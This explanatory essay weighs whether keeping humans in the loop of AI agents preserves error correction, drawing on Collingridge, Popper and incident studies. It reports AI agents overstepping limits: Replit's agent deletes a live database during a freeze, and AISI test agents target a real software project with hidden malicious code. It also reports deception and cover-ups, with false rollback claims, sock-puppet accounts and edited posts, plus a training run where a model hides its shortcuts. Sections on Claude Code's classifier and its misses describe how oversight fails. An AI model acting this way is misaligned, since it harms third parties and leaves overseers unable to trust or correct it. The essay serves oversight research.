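# Whether keeping humans in the loop of AI systems preserves society's capacity to correct errors

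## The argument and how to test it

An AI assistant gives advice or drafts text and leaves the action to a person, while an AI agent takes a series of actions itself, such as running commands on a computer or sending messages, often with nobody checking each step. Companies began to market agents built on large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) in late 2024, and researchers, lawyers and engineers have argued since about how much agents should do without a person's consent.

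One argument for building AI assistants rather than agents is that assistants preserve society's ability to correct errors. Every way of making decisions produces some mistakes, so it matters a lot whether a society can find its mistakes while it can still do something about them. When people make the decisions, they can notice that something has gone wrong and reverse it. According to this argument, agents act too fast and too obscurely for that. Keeping people in this role is usually called having a "human in the loop".

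### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given step until a person decides or approves it. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the system acts without any human input. The first two arrangements differ in practice when the person does nothing, perhaps because she is asleep or busy. The action then goes ahead if she is on the loop, but not if she is in it.

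The vocabulary comes from the military. Intentful's *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, a newsletter history of the terms, quotes a US Air Force planning document of May 2009 that expected people to move from being "in the loop" to monitoring drones from "on the loop". Saving manpower was a large part of the motive, and the plan cut the number of pilots for fifty combat air patrols from 570 to 150. Three years later Human Rights Watch used the division into in, on and out of the loop in its campaign against autonomous weapons. It counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was very limited, a caution that applies well beyond weapons.

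Assistant and agent are two ends of a scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines. At level five the computer picks an action and carries it out if the operator approves. At level six it carries the action out unless the operator objects in time. The boundary between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop falls between those two levels.

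*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels, each named for the user's role. An operator directs everything the agent does. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent fails or reaches a risky step. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Most systems called agents are not yet fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing definitions.

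A single product can sit at several points on the scale. A coding agent might read files freely but ask before deleting one. So whether a human is in the loop depends on the particular action.

### The premises

The argument has three premises, and a critic can accept some of them and reject the others.

1. When a person decides, somebody is responsible, and that person has reasons that others can question. A colleague or an appeals panel can ask an official why she refused an application, and a bad answer points to what went wrong.
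2. People work slowly, and this limits how many mistakes accumulate before feedback arrives.
3. Agents remove both protections, because they act faster than feedback returns and because their steps are hard to reconstruct.

The first premise holds only if the person actually made the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading supplies a name but no reasons. The premise also somewhat overstates people's ability to explain their decisions, since they do not always know or admit why they chose as they did, and an agent's log may hold more detail than a clerk's memory. The second premise depends on timely feedback. If complaints take a year to arrive, a slow office will accumulate errors too.

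The third premise has a plausible mechanism. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes agents that take many steps without exposing a failure to the user. The agent continues from incorrect information about the state of its task, the error spreads to later actions, and the user has fewer chances to step in. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (2025), a study of people who run several agents together, one participant described inaccuracies that compounded when one agent's error fed into another. This is one user's account and doesn't indicate how often the problem occurs. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that people have trouble overriding systems that operate at superhuman speed and scale, especially where agents interact with other agents, and that nobody understands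 very well how agents reach their decisions.

### Collingridge and Popper

The argument is an older idea about technology, applied to AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow". His example was the car, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when no one could have foreseen the air pollution it would cause. The pollution is now obvious, but change is hard because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in a technology's survival grow up around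 it, which creates a political obstacle to change.

Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, as he did not expect better forecasting to solve this. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the definition that a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when its costs are small and can be eliminated quickly and at little expense. Collingridge regarded two other rules as equivalent, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open. In practice this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs where nobody knows what a remedy would cost. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list the warning signs he looked for in his case studies, which included high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems,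 nuclear power and the space shuttle. The signs included long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

People need to be able to correct both an AI system's individual decisions and the decision to use the system. A tax office that uses an agent should want to notice and reverse a wrong assessment. It should also want to be able to return to human assessors after five years, which may be much harder because the people who knew the work have left or lost practice. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's dilemma to the broader deployment of AI. Developers keep deploying systems in critical sectors, so the harm may become visible only after it is significant. The paper also notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome.

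Corrigibility takes resources, as Collingridge himself said. Croy, a philosopher, objected that no one can know how much it will take early on, when the advice is supposed to help. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor it either. Croy granted that mistakes are inevitable, but argued that if they are rare or trivial, an expensive system for catching them is a waste. A sufficiently urgent goal, such as finding a cure for AIDS, can also justify a less flexible path. Croy concluded, more modestly than Collingridge, that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible.

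Croy then applied this to a choice schools faced in the 1990s, which was much like the present one. They could buy expert systems, which took over decisions from teachers, or decision support systems, which gave teachers information and analysis. Croy judged decision support the more corrigible path, because teachers adapt to new situations and can learn from a single case, unless computers came to rival or exceed people in judgment and learning. On those terms, the preference for decision support ends in each field where machines catch up.

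Genus and Stirling trace much of Collingridge's thinking to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper contrasted "piecemeal social engineering" with "utopian" attempts to rebuild society from a blueprint. The piecemeal reformer changes one institution at a time, compares the results with what he expected, and avoids reforms so complex that nobody can tell which cause had which effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper's defence of democracy has the same basis. He valued elections because they let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, before the rulers do too much damage, and not because he thought the majority was always right.

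This matters for AI because it separates two claims that people often confuse. Someone can defend human control on the grounds that people who still make decisions can change course, however good or bad any one decision is, without claiming that people decide better than machines.

Popper's method of piecemeal reform works only under certain conditions. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* objects that decades of piecemeal reform produced the American health care system, with each fix creating a problem for the next one. On this view, small steps lead to improvement when feedback is quick and accurate and the people who receive it have an incentive to respond. A human reviewer who never learns how her decisions turned out has neither the feedback nor the incentive. People can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, argues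 that Popper's account of rationality covers the choice of means but not the choice of ends, and that piecemeal reform is hard to distinguish from utopian reform without an account of both. When a content filter deletes a borderline post, some people see an error and others see the filter doing its job, and faster correction doesn't settle that disagreement.

### Applying it to agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users cede more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They place systems on five levels. At the lowest, the model's output doesn't affect how the program runs. At the second level the model picks between branches a programmer wrote, at the third it calls functions with inputs it chooses, and at the fourth it decides whether to take another step.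 At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The paper considers how fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as the level rises. On accuracy, for example, a wrong output at a lower level leads to a badly chosen tool. In an agent that takes many steps, the errors cascade and can be slow and difficult to find and fix.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy brings benefits, including more help for the user and sometimes more efficiency. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, and find no clear benefit in full autonomy. They draw on product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, which give reasons to expect certain risks to rise but don't measure by how much. Their levels of autonomy describe what the model controls inside the program, not whether anyone approves the result. A coding agent that writes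 and runs scripts therefore fits the description of the top level even if a programmer approves every run, although the paper's text reserves "fully autonomous" for code beyond predefined constraints.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports the argument, and it also shows that people needed a second source of evidence and time to consult it before taking an irreversible step.

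Others have taken the same side, as the titles *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) show.

An older essay, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, takes the opposing view. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could run in a "tool mode". In Karnofsky's distinction, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the answer for a person to use or ignore, as Google Maps displays a route, whereas an agent carries out the action.

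Branwen gives two reasons for doubting that tools will last. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it improves. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, improving everything else can make the whole at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, improving the rest can at most double its speed. A rival who removes the overseer escapes that limit. The second reason is that agents will become better than tools even at answering questions, because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns more from them.

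Branwen also argues that people get worse at checking a tool as they come to trust it, because they examine its answers less and their own skill fades. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as small as a misclick. Chess is a favourable case for this point because its rules are fixed and every game has an undisputed result. Players could therefore see when their contribution turned negative, but an official who decides on permits or parole has no such result to judge by.

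The essay mostly forecasts what people will build, and one can accept the forecast while thinking it unwise to build those things. The forecast has held up reasonably well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the same reasons for the laboratories' work on agents, namely that it makes business sense and users want it. *Regulating AI Agents* likewise concedes that oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work on its own. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge had already counted competition among the obstacles to correcting technologies in general, because rivals end up perfecting the same approach and stop looking at others. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change.

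### Mistakes before correction

How dangerous speed is depends on how soon somebody notices a problem. A simple model makes the relation plain:

mistakes before correction = decisions per day × error rate × response time in days

Response time runs from the making of a mistake to the moment someone stops it, and it includes the time taken to notice. With some invented figures:

| Who decides | Decisions per day | Error rate | Response time | Mistakes before correction |
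|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 100 | 2% | 30 days | 60 |
| Agent, error noticed quickly | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1 day | 50 |
| Agent, error noticed slowly | 10,000 | 0.5% | 30 days | 1,500 |

The agent's error rate is a quarter of the staff's, but it makes a hundred times as many decisions, so it makes 50 mistakes a day while they make 2. To stay within the staff's total of 60 mistakes, its operators have to stop an error within 1.2 days, or about 29 hours. If they still take a month to notice, the agent needs an error rate of 0.02%, or one mistake in 5,000 decisions. Working at human pace therefore protects only as a substitute for fast detection, and it is an inefficient substitute if fast detection is available.

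It is also fair to compare mistakes over the same number of cases. The agent handles 300,000 cases in thirty days. People with a 2% error rate would make 6,000 mistakes on that many cases, if an office could hire enough of them. An office with a long backlog might reasonably prefer the agent's 1,500 mistakes.

The model treats all mistakes as equally serious. It also assumes that one mistake does not cause another, so it undercounts errors when they cascade. Nor does it account for how similar the mistakes are. A fault in one agent can recur in every similar case, while a hundred officials tend to make different mistakes. The agent's errors may therefore be worse in total but easier to spot, and a single repair may end them all.

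An approval step adds a factor of 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of mistakes that reviewers stop (their catch rate). Reviewers who catch half would cut the 1,500 to 750. One common reply to the argument is that approval is often a rubber stamp, so *c* is close to zero. The other is that review is too slow, so decisions per day fall to the number reviewers can read.

### Reversibility and the four steps

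Stopping a mistake doesn't help the people it has already affected. Helping them depends on the action's reversibility, meaning how fully and how easily someone can undo its effects. Reversibility doesn't depend on who decides to take the action. Whether a person or an AI agent is responsible, a deleted file can be restored from a recent backup, but a confidential message can't be unread once the wrong recipient has read it. Requiring a person's approval adds a chance to refuse an action before it happens, but doesn't make the action easier to undo.

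A human in the loop is therefore most useful where an action is irreversible, since a quick response afterwards can't help. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that rollback, or restoring an earlier state, may be impossible for some agent actions. Where an action is easy to undo, a human on the loop with good alarms may be enough. Speed still matters in those cases because somebody has to do the undoing, and 1,500 small repairs are a large job. Many actions also become harder to reverse over time, as other people and systems act on the results.

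Error correction takes four steps: noticing a mistake, tracing its cause, stopping its repetition, and undoing or repairing the harm. Each can fail on its own. An engineer may see immediately that data has vanished but spend days finding out why. An agency may know which rule is at fault but keep applying it for months because no one has the authority to suspend it. A fault may be fixed the same day, but after the money has been spent. The three premises also apply to different steps. Having a responsible person with reasons helps mainly with tracing, while human pace gives people time to notice and stop mistakes, and neither helps much with repair.

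To examine a real case, we can ask who found the error, how long that took, and whether anyone could undo the harm. If the person in the loop found the error, the design worked as its defenders say it does. Often somebody else finds it, such as a customer with a wrong bill, an auditor, or an automatic alarm. The person in the loop then deserves no credit for noticing the error, even if they later traced and fixed the fault.

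## Agents that acted without approval: a deleted database and a targeted software project

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. A year later, agents in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Nobody had approved either action. Both incidents bear on the premise that agents act too obscurely for people to correct them. They also bear on the common reply that computers can log every step an agent takes, which no office does for its staff, and that a backup can restore whatever the agent deletes.

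### The Replit deletion

Replit's customers describe the software they want in ordinary English, and an agent writes and runs the code, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business software entrepreneurs, tried the service in July 2025 and posted about it as he went.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts those posts in order. On 12 July Lemkin was pleased with a prototype he had built in a few hours, and by the 17th he was hooked. On the 18th he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. Then he found that it had deleted his database. Fortune (2025) reports the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

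Lemkin had a freeze on all changes in place at the time and had told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it, according to screenshots that SFist (2025) describes. When he questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. The admission fits what happened, but the explanation deserves little weight because a language model produces an account of its own motives the same way it produces any other text, and the account may not match what led to the command.

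Lemkin discovered the deletion himself on the ninth day of his experiment, according to Tom's Hardware. One of his posts suggests that the deletion happened between two working sessions, so he probably noticed within a day. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that the company had seen Lemkin's post, which suggests that Replit learned of the problem from its customer.

The deletion was reversible, but the agent delayed the repair by wrongly telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. He later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the claim at once.

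Lemkin had told the agent to get his approval, but nothing in Replit's software made it wait. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. In practice he was "on the loop", able to intervene but with nothing to alert him when he needed to. The incident shows that a written instruction is a poor substitute for a technical barrier. It is not evidence about how well people review an agent's requests, because this agent never made one.

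Masad's fixes mostly limited what the agent could reach. Replit began to separate each customer's development database, where the agent can experiment, from the production database, which holds live data. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent discusses plans without changing anything. SaaStr judged that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. If so, the most effective protection would not have required a human to review the agent's actions.

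### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. It ran seven models through 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of those attempts agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

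Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run out of 35. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, citing the institute's technical report, says the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the web for terms from its fictional scenario, and a coincidental match led it to an unrelated public software project. It wrongly concluded that compromising this project would help it enter the simulated network. It then proposed a code change that looked like a bug fix but hid something malicious, and it used invented identities to vouch for the change.

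Reuters (2026) identified the person who spotted the hidden code as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He was looking for projects to contribute to because more than 20 internship applications had failed. Demir posted a warning, but two accounts, both operated by the agent, contradicted him in detail, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He checked his reasoning with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by the warning. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, then rejected the change for security reasons. AISI's report confirms that a human maintainer refused the malicious code.

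A human was in the loop in the strict sense, since the change could not enter the project until the maintainer accepted it, and the design worked. But the maintainer had help from a passer-by who had no duty to look and who was helped by an AI assistant. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The institute's own staff found out separately on the morning of 28 July, when security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so they took about three days to respond to the earliest actions, and almost all of that time passed before the alert. AISI had general monitoring for its systems but none built to watch this evaluation as it ran.

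AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. Gooding reports that in a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automatic scanner before PyPI removed it. No one had to approve the package before it was used. The contrast favours an approval step, although two incidents with different tasks can't show how much difference such a step usually makes.

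The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real. The incident shows that agents can behave this way without being told to, but it gives little idea of how often they would in ordinary use.

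### What 290 reports show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. ("YOLO mode" means settings that let an agent act without asking.) The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In 158 reports, an agent did confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 described a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and then reviewed its work.

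For the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, they recorded how the agent reacted, whether the user noticed and whether anyone could recover the files. The percentages exclude reports that lacked the relevant information.

| Outcome | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| Agent acknowledged the harm and apologised | 21% |
| Agent gave a false account | 11% |
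| User noticed immediately | 83% |
| User noticed later | 10% |
| User remained unaware | 8% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
| Some or all of the data was lost for good | 40% |

People rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share of unnoticed harm could be a good deal higher than the 83% suggests. The cases in which the user stayed unaware came from security researchers and typically involved the theft of passwords or keys. The 40% may be too pessimistic, because someone who restores a file in a minute has little reason to post about it.

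Errors are also relatively easy to notice in software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that programs can check an agent's code automatically and that errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work.

User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues counted. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not show what the command would do. The 105 reports are therefore not a count of people who looked at a request and made the wrong decision. An approval request for a routine installation script, for instance, shows the script's name but none of its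 code, so even a careful reviewer could approve it without knowing what it would do.

So in at least 74 of the 105 cases, approval was switched off and an unclear prompt was not part of the problem. This gives some support to the objection that human approval is often a rubber stamp, since people abandoned a check that had become a nuisance. The cases don't show what share of dangerous commands users catch, because when a user refuses one, no files are lost and nobody writes a report.

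Zhong and colleagues concluded that failures in the software around the model contributed to more reports (218) than the model's own mistakes did (168). For example, automatic filters check the text of a command rather than its effect, so a filter that blocks the usual deletion command leaves many other ways to delete a file.

### Whether agents hide their errors

"Hiding" can mean several things, and the evidence for each differs. Most often the agent fails to register the damage. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward announced that no problems had occurred. A user who relies on the agent's summary will be misled, but can discover the deletion by checking the folder. False accounts, such as invented test results, are less common and harder to deal with, because they supply false evidence that the work went well.

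In AISI's worst run, the agent received Demir's warning and then edited its earlier posts, rewrote the record of its changes and presented the malicious code as an accidental leftover. Whether or not a language model can intend to deceive, this had the effect of a cover-up, because it made the mistake harder to trace for anyone who had only the public record.

Training can make agents less open about what they do. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to see how they reached a result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering a test so that it passes. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released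 model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google compared this with a similar run after it had removed the reasoning from view. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the silence. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth. The developers had meant to discourage a fault but had partly trained the model to stop mentioning it. Still, almost two-thirds of the shortcuts were visible in the reasoning at the end, so reading it was still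 useful. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a released model.

Errors may also spread from one agent to another. AISI reports that during the July test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Gooding reports another case, in which an agent put the access key to a GitHub account in a public file, and agents in separate runs found the key and took control of the account.

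This matters most for preventing a mistake from recurring. Stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has already made public, so a reviewer who catches one bad result may have done nothing about other agents that have picked up the material. When agents can build on one another's misconduct, noticing a mistake late does more harm than one would expect from the number of mistakes per day.

### Logs and backups

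This case supports the reply that agents leave better records than people, at least for tracing what they did. AISI had transcripts of all 122 runs, containing 212,840 messages. Staff used automatic scanning and expert reading to establish that 10 runs were affected, when the alert had pointed to only one. An investigator reconstructing three days of a human hacker's work would rarely have comparable records.

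The same transcripts did not help anyone notice the problem, because they accumulated for three days before anyone checked them for trouble. Reading them all at ten seconds a message would take about 590 hours, or nearly fifteen weeks of full-time work. People can find problems quickly in a log of that size only if software reads it first. AISI now plans monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen.

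It also matters who holds the log and who can change it. Demir and the maintainer could not see AISI's transcripts. They had the agent's public posts, which the agent could edit. Written reasoning has a similar problem, because training can change what a model writes there, as Google's result shows. A command log kept by separate software is more reliable if the agent has no access to it, because a deletion the model left out of its reasoning would still appear in the log. Even then, the log may not show which files changed, as with the installation script.

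Backups eventually worked for Lemkin. Replit's public documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but Lemkin lacked reliable advice that he could use it. After the incident, Replit required its agent to consult the company's documentation so that it could suggest a restore when one was available.

Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Backups also expire. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers on its Core plan get seven days of history for a production database, so a deletion that nobody notices for two weeks may be permanent. Whether an action can be reversed therefore depends partly on how quickly someone notices it.

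Programmers often rely on Git, the standard tool for keeping a project's history, for backup. Zhong and colleagues note that Git covers only selected files within a project, while 42% of the reports of harm or attacks involved damage outside the project. They also note that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else.

Their alternative is a file system called YoloFS, which holds all of an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent works without asking about each command, and after each one it sees a list of the files that changed. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and agents detected and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it because it was held in the separate area. On 112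 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

This arrangement keeps a human in the loop only when changes become permanent, so the agent can run at full speed until then. It also gives the reviewer a list of effects, which is more useful to read than a string of commands. The system's own designers ran the tests, and the tests don't show how carefully tired reviewers would read that list.

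Logs and backups cannot take back leaked information. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harm and attacks in the 290-report study, so YoloFS prompts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. The AISI agent also sent files and messages to real people under false names, and the institute could not establish whether the recipients had opened them. It could notify the recipients afterwards, but it could not reverse what the agent had done.

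## Claude Code's permission prompts and the automatic check that replaced them

Unlike Lemkin's agent, which deleted his database without asking, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had standard settings until August 2026 that made it wait for the user's approval before almost every step that could do damage. Software thus enforced a human in the loop in the strict sense, so Claude Code is a good test of the objection that human approval is often a rubber stamp. Anthropic has since made an automatic check the default, and it published figures on how many dangerous commands people and the check each stop.

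### How the prompts worked

Anthropic now calls the older system of permission prompts manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files freely in this mode but pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so the user can approve or refuse each one. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the automatic check as an optional preview in March 2026, every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) still needed approval by default.

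Many users had found ways to avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Most of them had made the rule very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off. One would expect such habits to lead to the damage that Zhong and colleagues linked to automatic approval.

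Users who did see a prompt approved it 97% of the time. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Neither figure proves that users approved requests without properly checking them, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 of them were harmless.

Surveys suggest that many people don't read permission requests closely. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

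In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading passwords and other secrets. People who carefully reviewed the agent's code did this almost as often (61%) as people who didn't (67%). Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

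### How the automatic check decides

The check is a second AI model, called a classifier, that reviews the agent's proposed actions before they run. Most actions never reach it. Claude Code first applies the user's rules about what to allow, forbid or ask about, but ignores very broad permissions while the check is on. It then allows actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The classifier reviews everything else, including most shell commands and web requests.

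The classifier works in two stages. A fast pass gives a yes-or-no result and leans towards blocking, and a slower pass reasons through whatever the fast one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of earlier commands, which could contain hostile text.

The classifier's decision depends largely on whether the user authorised the particular action. If a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server, the classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

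When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. The user can also open a list of refused actions and approve one by hand. There can't be a similar list of dangerous actions that the classifier wrongly allowed, so users see its false alarms much more easily than its misses.

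With the check on, a person is no longer in the loop for most actions, and she is on the loop only if she is watching. She can still require a prompt for chosen steps. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of a rule that forces a prompt each time the agent sends code to a shared repository, while the check handles the rest. Anthropic made the check the default for its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By December it was the default on every plan for people running the newest version in a terminal or VS Code, according to the current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

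Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. In a separate test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the check let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent. The company conceded that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, the check was "arguably a regression".

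### The trial of 1,053 testers

To find out how many people are that careful, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Anthropic also tested the automatic check on the same commands.

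People stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

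Using both the automatic check and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding the person therefore raises the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points, but that person has to answer every request.

People stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check stopped. An independent second reviewer, as likely to notice the missed commands as any others, would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the check apparently tended to look harmless to people too. This calculation applies to people who see every request. Someone who sees only the few cases that the check can't settle might examine them much more carefully, but the trial didn't test that.

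The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous request appeared, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful to begin with.

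Fatigue accounts for the smaller part of the failure. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so if every reviewer were that fresh, the catch rate would rise only from 13.6% to about 17%. The agent in the earlier example makes 1,500 mistakes before anyone notices. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of them would reduce the total to about 1,300, while a check that caught 89% would reduce it to 165.

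The result is strong evidence for the rubber-stamp objection as it applies to single commands, but 13.6% is probably too low for people doing their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose. A programmer who knows that a folder holds the only copy of her client's data has a reason to read a deletion command and can recognize the folder in it. However, the testers knew they were being observed, which usually makes people more careful.

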